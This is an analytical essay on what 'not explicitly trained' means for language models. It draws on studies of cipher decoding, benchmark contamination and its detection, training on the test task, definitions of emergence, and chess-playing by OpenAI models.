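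Sutskever went further in his interview with Patel, suggesting that a good enough model could work out what a person with far more insight than the rest of us would do, even if no such person exists. This is a claim about how well models generalize. The shared minimum can't support it, because no training document records what that person did. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, Sutskever discussed why people generalize better than models.

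If any understanding that improves prediction counts as trained by the text, it is hard to think of an ability that would be evidence against the view. To test the view, we need a case where it implies that a model will do badly.

### Ciphers as a test

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found such cases in *Embers of Autoregression*. ("Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They reasoned that neural networks generally do better on tasks they have seen more often, so models that learn tasks from web text should be better at tasks that are common there than at equally simple tasks that are rare. They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule alone determines that answer.

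McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and anyone who can undo a shift of 3 can undo a shift of 2. But people use some shifts more often than others. Internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. They found that these three were the most common in C4, a large collection of web text.

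GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given sentences to decode with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. Every prompt included the shift and a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all 22 others. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with every other shift.

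The same pattern appeared in other tasks. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Write a sentence in Pig Latin | usual ending "-ay": 39% | invented ending "-uv": 13% |

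The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages often show a temperature next to its conversion. Sorting is a useful check because alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order appear about equally often. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to sort numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. To test whether tokenization was the obstacle, they also had GPT-4 spell 1,000 single-token words, and it spelled 99.9% correctly.

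I find this strong evidence that these abilities came from demonstrations in the text. If GPT-4 had acquired a general ability to shift letters, it should have handled a shift of 2. But its performance doesn't match frequency perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4, which is plausible but hard to check.

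The scores on the rare versions aren't all close to zero, either. McCoy and colleagues made up the "-uv" language themselves, yet GPT-4 got 13% of the sentences right, so something it had learned from ordinary Pig Latin must have carried over. The study used simple prompts and measured only which versions were harder. McCoy and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models can't do the rare ones.

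### Likely answers

To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied how likely the sentences were. They took the likely sentences from a news site and made the unlikely ones by replacing some of the words with improbable ones and then shuffling the order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. When they asked it to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

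They explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to p(input | output) × p(output). The first factor measures how well the output fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the output is as a piece of writing. If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But if its decoding is slightly uncertain, the second factor will bias its output toward likelier text.

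In one test, GPT-4 should have decoded a sentence as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but it wrote "own" instead of "owl". To see how this can happen, suppose the coded letters favor "owl" over "own" by nine to one, but the preceding words, "a bridge of their", favor "own" by a thousand to one. The model will then favor "own" by about 111 to one. GPT-4 was much less able to decode rarer shifts, and it sometimes produced famous lines instead. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor, coded with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be".

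An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows the same tendency in GPT-4o, a later model. The coded text was "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3. GPT-4o explained the method correctly and answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but GPT-4o replaced the first, the meaningless string "rakibo", with an English word.

### Models trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on a preview version. It did much better than the earlier models on the rare versions of tasks, and often did about as well on those as on the common versions. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on those made from the second letters.

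Web text still influenced o1, though. In the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, the gap between common and rare versions returned. With likely sentences, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but with less likely sentences it did better with 13. For both ciphers and acronyms, it also wrote far more reasoning tokens on the rare version than on the common one.

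Later results suggest that the rarity of a shift can hardly matter when the answers are likely words. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on coded seven-letter words, with 25 words for each of the 25 shifts, and prompted them to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without special training in reasoning, decoded 44% of the words, and GPT-4o decoded 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, on its highest setting, decoded 98.4%. Even if it made no mistakes on the three common shifts, it averaged at least 98% on the other 22. The test included only likely words, so it can't show whether o3-mini would also be accurate on unlikely ones.

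Improvements from reinforcement learning make it less plausible that ordinary text supervised every capability of a current model. By rewarding correct answers, reinforcement learning can give a model practice on kinds of problems that rarely appear online. These improvements don't refute the view that base models learn tasks from demonstrations in text.

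## The case that test questions and test tasks leaked into training

A model can learn a task from natural demonstrations in its training data and then perform it on new material. But it can also score well on a test because the training data contained the test itself, or something close to it, in which case the score is poor evidence of general ability. Developers have checked for this since GPT-2.

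There are at least four things that can leak:

1. The exact question with its answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.
2. A paraphrase or near-duplicate. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a list of lists into one simple list. Olmo 3's training data contains a differently written function that does the same job.
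3. The source text without the answer. In the reading test SQuAD2, a model answers questions about a passage. Wherever Brown and colleagues inspected an overlap with GPT-3's training data, they found the passage there but not the questions and answers.
4. The task format. A model that has trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams may do better on a new exam because it has learned to respond with a letter.

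An exact copy or close paraphrase of a test question in the training data can reveal the answer, but the passage a question is based on usually doesn't, and the test prompt includes that passage anyway. Practice with a test's format reveals nothing about particular questions, and many researchers wouldn't call it contamination, but it may have changed some benchmark scores more than leaked questions have.

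### Matching strings of words

The standard way to look for leaks is to search for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its ability to handle huge collections. A program removes capital letters and punctuation from a test question, lists every run of n words in it, and looks up each run in the training data. Some developers match characters instead. The check in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes a 50-character string from the question, moves forward one word and repeats, then scores the question by the share of these strings found in the training data.

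The question "A baker sells 12 loaves a day for 3 dollars each. How much money does she earn in a week?" contains eight runs of 13 consecutive words. If a web page has the same question with "euros" instead of "dollars", all eight runs include the changed word, so a search for matching 13-word runs finds nothing. The question also contains 13 runs of eight words. Five of them don't include the changed word, so a search for eight-word runs would find the page. But one of the five is "how much money does she earn in a", which could easily occur in an unrelated problem. Shorter runs catch more copies but also produce more false matches, and neither length catches a translation or a thorough rewording.

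Radford and colleagues searched WebText, GPT-2's training data, for eight-word runs from test sets. On six common tests of language modeling, between 1% and 6% of the runs appeared in WebText, with an average of 3.2%. An average of 5.9% appeared in the tests' own training sets. Only 10 of the 273 items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had any overlap with WebText, and only one appeared in a context that gave away the answer. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, excluding every overlapping item lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

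About 15% of the news stories in CoQA, another reading test, were also in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on questions about those stories. The questions themselves came out too late to be in the training data. Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gave their results "a small but consistent benefit".

GPT-3's training set was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2's, so Brown and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent. They tried to remove all overlap with their benchmarks before training, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect instead. They counted a question as clean if it shared no run of 13 words with the training data. A question shorter than 13 words was clean if it didn't appear there in full. They then compared GPT-3's score on the clean questions with its score on all of them.

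For a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions. Yet most scores barely changed on the clean ones, and benchmarks with more flagged questions didn't show larger changes. Brown and colleagues looked more closely at six groups of results. One was the word puzzles, where leaving out the palindromes and other trivial matches made the test harder, which looked misleadingly like an effect of contamination. The other five were:

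| Benchmark | Share flagged | What the training data contained | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP (reading) | over 90% | the passages, without questions or answers | too few clean questions to measure |
| German-to-English translation | 25% | text in one language only, mostly news snippets | 1 to 2 points on a translation measure |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | some web pages that the question writers had used | 3 points lower on clean questions |
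| Winograd (pronouns) | 45% | 132 of the items, in a different format | 2.6% lower on clean questions |
| Four Wikipedia tests and the Children's Book Test (language modeling) | nearly all | the test text itself | results withheld |

GPT-3's training data contained 132 Winograd items, but its score fell only slightly when the flagged items were removed. Its score on PIQA also dropped without the flagged items, but leaks may not be the cause, because a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions people had copied from the web were easier. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the results on both tests with an asterisk.

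This is decent evidence that word-for-word copies didn't produce GPT-3's scores, but much weaker evidence about paraphrases, because Brown and colleagues' analysis counts a reworded question as clean. If the training data contained paraphrases of flagged and clean questions alike, both scores would be too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, objects that GPT-3 could have relied heavily on memorization in question answering, translation and even arithmetic without an n-gram search detecting it.

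### Matching meanings

To find paraphrases, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so a program can search for the texts whose lists are closest to that of a test question. A language model then judges whether each one is a duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They found at least one near-duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The usual filters would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. GPT-3's 13-word search removed 6.09% of those for CodeForces and 0.10% of those for MBPP. Combining all the filters they tried removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively.

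Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as a duplicate if it set the same task as the test question, set a broader task that includes it, or supplied the key insight. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who had learned it from a textbook wouldn't be cheating by using it in an exam. A figure of 100% for MBPP therefore suggests that the benchmark consists of standard exercises, which ordinary programming text demonstrates many times.

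They also tested how training on near-duplicates of test questions affects scores. They took 250 story puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or rewritten versions of half of them, with worked answers by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Before this training, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on the other half. Training on exact copies raised its accuracy to 87.9% on the puzzles it had seen and 87.3% on the ones it hadn't. Rewritten versions worked just as well, at 87.5% and 87.9%. Memorized answers can't explain the improvement on unseen puzzles, so Olmo 3 must have learned something about this kind of puzzle. The improvement didn't carry over to a different set of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those before and after training, so the comparison is weak.

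In a more realistic experiment, they mixed 500 rewritten puzzles into 9,500 ordinary training examples. Each original puzzle then had four near-duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP problems. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than copies trained without the duplicates. They found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's actual training data, so the experiment estimates how such duplicates would affect a score.

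The other benchmarks gave mixed results. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on unseen problems by 7 points, but it also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That looks more like learning to program than learning one test. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as partly shallow rather than illusory, and they warn against taking their work as a debunking of language models.

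Developers have also started to search for leaked test questions by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check that combines two measures of similarity with a language model as judge. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data, but these matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Pretraining data is harder to check because of its size. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* calls the cost of embedding very large datasets prohibitive.

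### New questions in an old style

Outsiders can't search training data that a company keeps private. They can check whether a model gives the exact wording of a test an unusually high probability, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which this signal was weak in modern models. They can also test the model on new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their company, Scale AI, had people write 1,205 similar problems without using language models, and kept the new benchmark, GSM1k, private. To check that the two sets matched, the researchers showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.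 People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

A model that had memorized GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at nearly every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, dropped little or not at all. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. So memorized questions inflated some scores but can't explain most of what these models could do.

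Leaked questions may not explain the whole drop either. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but those models' scores hardly dropped. The Math-Shepherd model had one of the largest drops, although it gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

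GSM1k is limited by how closely it copies GSM8K's style, because a model that has practiced on thousands of similar word problems will do well on both. The MuSR experiment shows how much such practice can help.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested GPT-3 models and several open ones on datasets released before or after each model's training data was collected, controlling for difficulty. The models did better on the older datasets. On classification tasks that couldn't have leaked, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common label.

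Li and Flanigan's result is much worse for the models than GSM1k's, but the two are compatible. Word problems for children are common online, so even a newly written one is a familiar kind of task, while a new dataset may contain a less familiar one. Li and Flanigan's result also concerns models from 2023 and earlier, and the lack of a statistically significant improvement doesn't prove that a model has no ability. Developers of vintage models apply the same idea more strictly by training only on text from before a chosen date.

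It can be hard to tell whether a task is new. Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* recounts how Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft, asked a GPT-4 chatbot to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language that builds pictures out of points, lines and shapes. The drawing became one of the best-known examples in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues. Bubeck maintained that GPT-4 hadn't copied it from the internet.

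Rogers and Luccioni reply that a newly written test may still resemble something in the training data, and that people, including researchers, can't necessarily judge how original their own ideas are. Their example from Bubeck and colleagues' paper is a test of theory of mind, but the objection applies equally to the unicorn drawing. TikZ code and descriptions of unicorns both exist online, so GPT-4 may have combined two familiar things even if nobody had posted that drawing. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't check how close the nearest example was.

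### Training on the test task

New questions don't remove the advantage of having practiced a format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measures this advantage in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training. It divides the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

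Newer models might do better simply because they used more computation, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's computation C as 6 × weights × training tokens. They then fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above it, and α is how fast it rises from there. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

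They then trained every model on the same examples before testing it again. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved a lot, often rising more than ten points from chance level, while the newer ones improved much less. The remaining differences between the two groups were small and not statistically significant.

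Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap deliberately. They trained copies of the older models on the practice material, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When they then trained both the originals and the copies on the material, the lead disappeared.

The format of the questions made a similar difference. ARC, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the tester compares the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each possible answer. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. They moved well ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, and they lost their lead on MMLU when the researchers put it into the cloze format. Practice with multiple choice explains both results better than memorization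 of MMLU, which should have left the newer models some advantage after the format changed and wouldn't have helped them with reformatted questions from ARC.

Training on the test task also explains some apparent emergence. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at around 10^22 arithmetic operations of training, the scale of a model with 6.9 billion weights. After the models practiced on 64,000 examples, accuracy began to rise at around 6 × 10^20 operations, about one-seventeenth as many and the scale of a model with 410 million weights. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation accounted for 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% afterwards.

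Schaeffer and colleagues traced such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but that doesn't fully explain the jump on MMLU. The jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which reflects how much probability a model gives to each option. Improvement became gradual in the cloze format, so a large part of what seemed to emerge on MMLU was the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

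### Whether practice teaches or reveals

Equal practice made the two groups of models perform equally well. The practice may have taught the older models an ability they lacked, or it may only have let them show an ability they already had.

For MMLU, the second explanation is more plausible. Before any practice, the older models did about as well as the newer ones in the cloze format, so they seem to have known about as much. The practice questions came to about 30 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training text. That is probably too little material, drawn from other exams, to have taught the models medicine, law and computer science.

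The evidence from GSM8K is less clear. The models practiced on about 200 million tokens of math problems, which is enough to teach them how to solve such problems as well as how to answer them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had no cloze test to show how much arithmetic the older models could already do. But models with more pretraining computation still scored higher after the same practice, so they must have learned something useful in pretraining.

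Whichever explanation is right, "nobody trained for it" is now often false as a claim about what developers intended. Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo all had instruction data in their pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixes after extensive tests of how different mixes affected benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But developers who choose pretraining data for its effect on a benchmark are aiming at the ability the benchmark measures, even if they keep all the benchmark's questions out of the data.

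## What "not explicitly trained" can mean for a next-token predictor

The phrase "not explicitly trained" mixes claims about what the developers intended, what the training text contained and what the loss rewarded. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of an ability while the others are false. For example, developers who choose pretraining data for its effect on a benchmark can't say that nobody trained for the benchmark. But they may never have labeled an example of the task, so they can still say they didn't train for it explicitly.

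### Not intended, not demonstrated, not rewarded

Rogers and Luccioni's two readings cover abilities for which the model saw no training data (Definition 3.5) and abilities that the model learned from its training data without the developers knowing it (Definition 3.6).

Rogers and Luccioni see little value in Definition 3.6. If an ability counts as emergent because nobody had looked for it in the data, then training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Definition 3.5 is more interesting but much harder to satisfy, because someone has to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's output. Outsiders can't do that when a company keeps its data secret. Even for models with public data, Rogers and Luccioni call such properties a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking", because researchers had no method for relating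 an output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text. Rogers (2024) repeats in a seminar abstract, *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, that nobody has established any such property.

This report adds a third sense to those in their paper. An ability is *not rewarded* if having it never improved the model's score on its training objective, which in pretraining is the loss. This sense needs a separate name because training can reward something that the data never shows. Othello-GPT's training data, for example, contained no boards, but keeping track of the board made the next move easier to predict.

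Definition 3.6 then corresponds to *not intended*, and Definition 3.5 to *not demonstrated*. Translation in GPT-2 was unintended only in the weak sense that nobody had picked it out from the other tasks on the web. The training text demonstrated translation, and predicting those examples correctly lowered the loss.

### Intention and surprise

Whether an ability was intended depends on what the developers knew, and that can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model turns out to be good at cryptic crosswords, and a month after its release an engineer finds a million solved crosswords in the training data. Under Definition 3.6, the ability was emergent when the model came out, but it is unclear whether it still is after the discovery.

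Researchers in artificial life, who build simulations and robots with lifelike behavior, had a similar problem in the 1990s. They were calling so many things emergent that the word was losing its value. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test inspired by Alan Turing's test for intelligence. It has three conditions:

1. Design: someone builds a system by describing how its parts interact locally.
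2. Observation: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes what the whole system does, in different terms. The observer may also be the designer.
3. Surprise: the connection between the two descriptions isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares, passes the test. It turns left on black squares and right on white ones, and switches the color of each square it lands on. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that continues forever in one direction. Few people who read the rules would expect that. A robot programmed to avoid obstacles and seek walls ends up following walls, but it fails the test because anyone who knows both behaviors can work out the result.

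Their most relevant example is a flock of simulated birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbors, steers in the same direction and stays close to them. The resulting flock splits around obstacles and rejoins. Ronald and colleagues say that this was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but that it arguably no longer qualifies, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. They say the judgment depends on "the sophistication of the observer".

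The test is stricter than Definition 3.6 in that it requires an observer who knows the design and is surprised anyway. If the training data is part of a language model's design, then someone who is surprised by a skill because they don't know what was in the data isn't a qualified observer, though their surprise counts under Definition 3.6.

But anything built from a neural network passes the test very easily. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply it to networks that recognize handwriting. An observer can know every connection and weight and still be unable to predict how the network will classify a new handwriting sample without doing the whole computation, so they conclude that the behavior is emergent. By that standard, almost everything a language model does is emergent, including tasks with millions of examples in its training text.

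Ronald and colleagues also mention that claims of surprise are more informative if researchers write down their expectations before they run the system. Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether an ability contradicted developers' expectations or whether they had never thought about it.

### Degrees of demonstration

Whether the data demonstrates a task doesn't depend on what anybody knew, so this sense looks more objective. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a demonstration. Suppose a model writes a decent sonnet about a dishwasher. Its training data might have contained:

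- the same sonnet
- a different sonnet about a dishwasher
- sonnets about other household objects
- love sonnets and, separately, dishwasher manuals
- a description of the rules for sonnets, but no sonnets

Most people would probably say that the data demonstrated the task in the second case and didn't in the last, but they would disagree about the cases in between. The claim that a task was "not demonstrated" is therefore incomplete until someone says how similarity is measured and how much is enough. Counting only exact copies would make almost every answer a model gives undemonstrated, including trivial rewordings, while counting any resemblance would mean that nothing written in English is undemonstrated.

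The choice of measure can change the conclusion. A researcher using GPT-3's 13-word filter could conclude that most of the programming benchmark MBPP was new to Olmo 3, but none of it was new by the measure of meaning that Spiesberger and colleagues used.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined one extreme in 1981, a machine now often called Blockhead. Its programmers have stored a good reply to every question anyone might ask, so it can converse like a person just by looking up answers. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating this kind of lookup as the default explanation of what a language model does, and then asking whether the evidence rules it out. This default is reasonable because neural networks can memorize the labels of millions of examples, even when the labels are random. Millière and Buckner argue that language models can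 also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

If they are right, searching for the closest training document isn't enough. The dishwasher sonnet may draw a little on thousands of poems and manuals, none of which looks much like it. To judge whether the model learned to write it from the data, we would need to know how much each kind of text contributes and how much is sufficient. Rogers and Luccioni said a method for this was missing.

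It is also harder to show that a task was absent from the training data than that it was present. A single passage can show that the task was demonstrated, but ruling this out requires searching everything the model was trained on, which may include text that was never public. Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI changed its default policy on training with data sent through its API only in spring 2023, so its models may have trained on difficult test questions that researchers had submitted to GPT-3. People also overlook duplicates in much smaller collections. A 2021 study by Lewis and colleagues, cited by Rogers and Luccioni, found that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' training data.

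### Selection of and selection for

The claim that training rewards an ability risks being empty. The next-token loss counts every token, so any ability that makes some token easier to predict is arguably rewarded. Sutskever's example of a detective novel applies this reasoning to understanding a plot. If "rewarded" means only that an ability would help to predict some possible text, then every ability that a person can show in writing is rewarded, and no experiment could show otherwise.

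In 1984 the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished *selection for* a trait from *selection of* a trait. As Sober (2010) restates it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a trait if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait have higher fitness on average (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Evolution selected animals whose hearts do both, but there was selection only for pumping.

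Sober explained the idea with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. When someone shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. In the version that Luque (2016) describes in *From Toys to Games*, the smallest balls are also the green ones. The toy therefore selects both the small balls and the green ones, but it selects *for* smallness, because size is what lets a ball through. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, while a large green one would have got stuck. Hodges' Model (2017), a blog, reproduces Sober's own summary from 1984: "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects."

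In next-token training, the counterpart of a ball's size is the probability that the model gives to the true next token. We can say that training rewarded an ability if having it improved the model's predictions on the text it trained on. A model can also have an ability that training did not reward. The ability may never have been used during training, or it may have come along with another ability that caused all of the improvement, as the green color came along with smallness.

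Biologists distinguish such traits by imagining or creating cases where one occurs without the other. Sober suggests asking how well an animal would do if its heart pumped silently, or thumped without pumping. When two genes always occur together, geneticists can knock out each one separately. For a language model, the equivalent is to find inputs on which two abilities that coincide in the training text would produce different outputs.

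McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers. On web text, a general ability to undo these ciphers gives nearly the same predictions as separate habits for the few common shifts. The predictions differ on rare shifts, where GPT-4 almost always failed. This suggests that training had rewarded the habits, and that GPT-4 had no general ability for training to reward.

Sober wrote his 2010 paper in reply to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that if two traits occur in exactly the same organisms, natural selection can't favor one over the other, because it has no mind to tell them apart. Sober answered that a mindless process still has causes, and that whether pumping blood helped animals survive is an ordinary causal question. This seems right, and it applies to training too, though a model with a general rule and a model with a set of habits can make identical predictions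 on all the training text. The loss then doesn't favor either, so we can't tell from the data which one training will produce. But once we have a particular model, there is a fact about whether a rule or a set of habits produced its predictions, and researchers can investigate it.

The toy sorts balls without changing them, while gradient descent changes a single network. Luque explains that Sober meant natural selection to work like the toy. Sober compares it to a class that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The entry requirement explains why everyone in the room can read, but not how any of them learned. Gradient descent looks more like teaching the children to read than like the entry requirement.

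Luque's criticism of the toy helps to answer this worry. He replaces it with a game in which blue balls copy themselves faster than red balls of the same size, and nothing is filtered out. There is still selection for being blue, but none for size. The distinction therefore depends on which property causes the outcome, not on sorting, and we can ask which property that is in gradient descent too.

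### Chess in language models

Chess is a good test of all three senses because people were very surprised by it and some facts about the training data came out later. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of holding a conversation. Users soon discovered that it could play chess. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes a program that gave the model a header naming two famous players, followed by the moves so far in PGN, the usual notation for chess games online. The program then played whatever move the model predicted next. The model beat Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, and made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, recalls reports that it played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player.

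Carlini wrote that readers should be "very surprised" by a language model's ability to play chess, because language models aren't designed for it. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data had included chess games in PGN, and only games with players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024), who quotes the passage, thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then.

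The disclosure is about GPT-4, so we have to infer that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, a forum post, gives evidence from two other OpenAI models, which were prompted with only the marker that separates documents. About 4% of the documents davinci-002 wrote were chess games, as were 1% of babbage-002's. Chess games are short, so they probably make up a smaller share of the tokens, and the post acknowledges that they may have come from later fine-tuning. Even so, these percentages are high for a skill that was assumed to be untrained.

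**Was it intended?** GPT-4's chess, at least, is hard to call unintended, because someone at OpenAI included chess games in the training data and left out those of weaker players. But outsiders were still surprised. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), published almost a year after the disclosure, described language models as having "at most, been trained on some chess-adjacent texts". Rogers and Luccioni had used ChatGPT's chess to illustrate Definition 3.6, reasoning that the web is full of game transcripts. They were right about the source of the skill, but the developers seem to have known more about it than the definition allows.

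Even then, the data didn't guarantee that a model would show the skill. GPT-4 couldn't finish a chess game against Carlini without making illegal moves. According to Willison, the blogger Dynomight later got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by giving it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing a new one. So some of the apparent lack of ability came from the prompt.

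If the training data included large numbers of chess games, it certainly demonstrated the task of playing chess, but it did not demonstrate every position the model can play. Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, and the model still played "remarkably well". He also tested it on several thousand puzzles from real games on the website Lichess, which are public, so the model may have trained on some of them. But Carlini also constructed absurd sequences of legal moves that led to the same positions, including one in which a player gives away a queen for no reason. The model can hardly have memorized these sequences, and it did about half as well with them as with the real games. That is a large drop, but a model that could only recall games should have done much worse.

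Training rewarded chess skill, but only up to a point, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, each a single token, and strong players choose the best move 60% of the time and split the rest of their choices evenly among the other 29.

| What the model does | Probability it gives the best move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only which moves are legal | 0.03 | 3.40 |
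| Knows the best move and how often people play it | 0.60 | 2.02 |
| Almost always plays the best move | 0.99 | 3.20 |

Recognizing the best move lowers the loss a lot, so training selected for that ability. But a model that always plays the best move has almost as high a loss as one that knows only the rules. Training favors playing as well as the people in the data do. OpenAI's filter removed weaker players, which brought that standard closer to good chess.

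Carlini found a chess position where a likely move is not a good one. In the Bongcloud, a joke opening, White brings out the king on the second move, which is terrible. The best response is to play normally, but people online often respond with the same joke, and so did the model. Training by self-play, which rewards winning, would not encourage this response.

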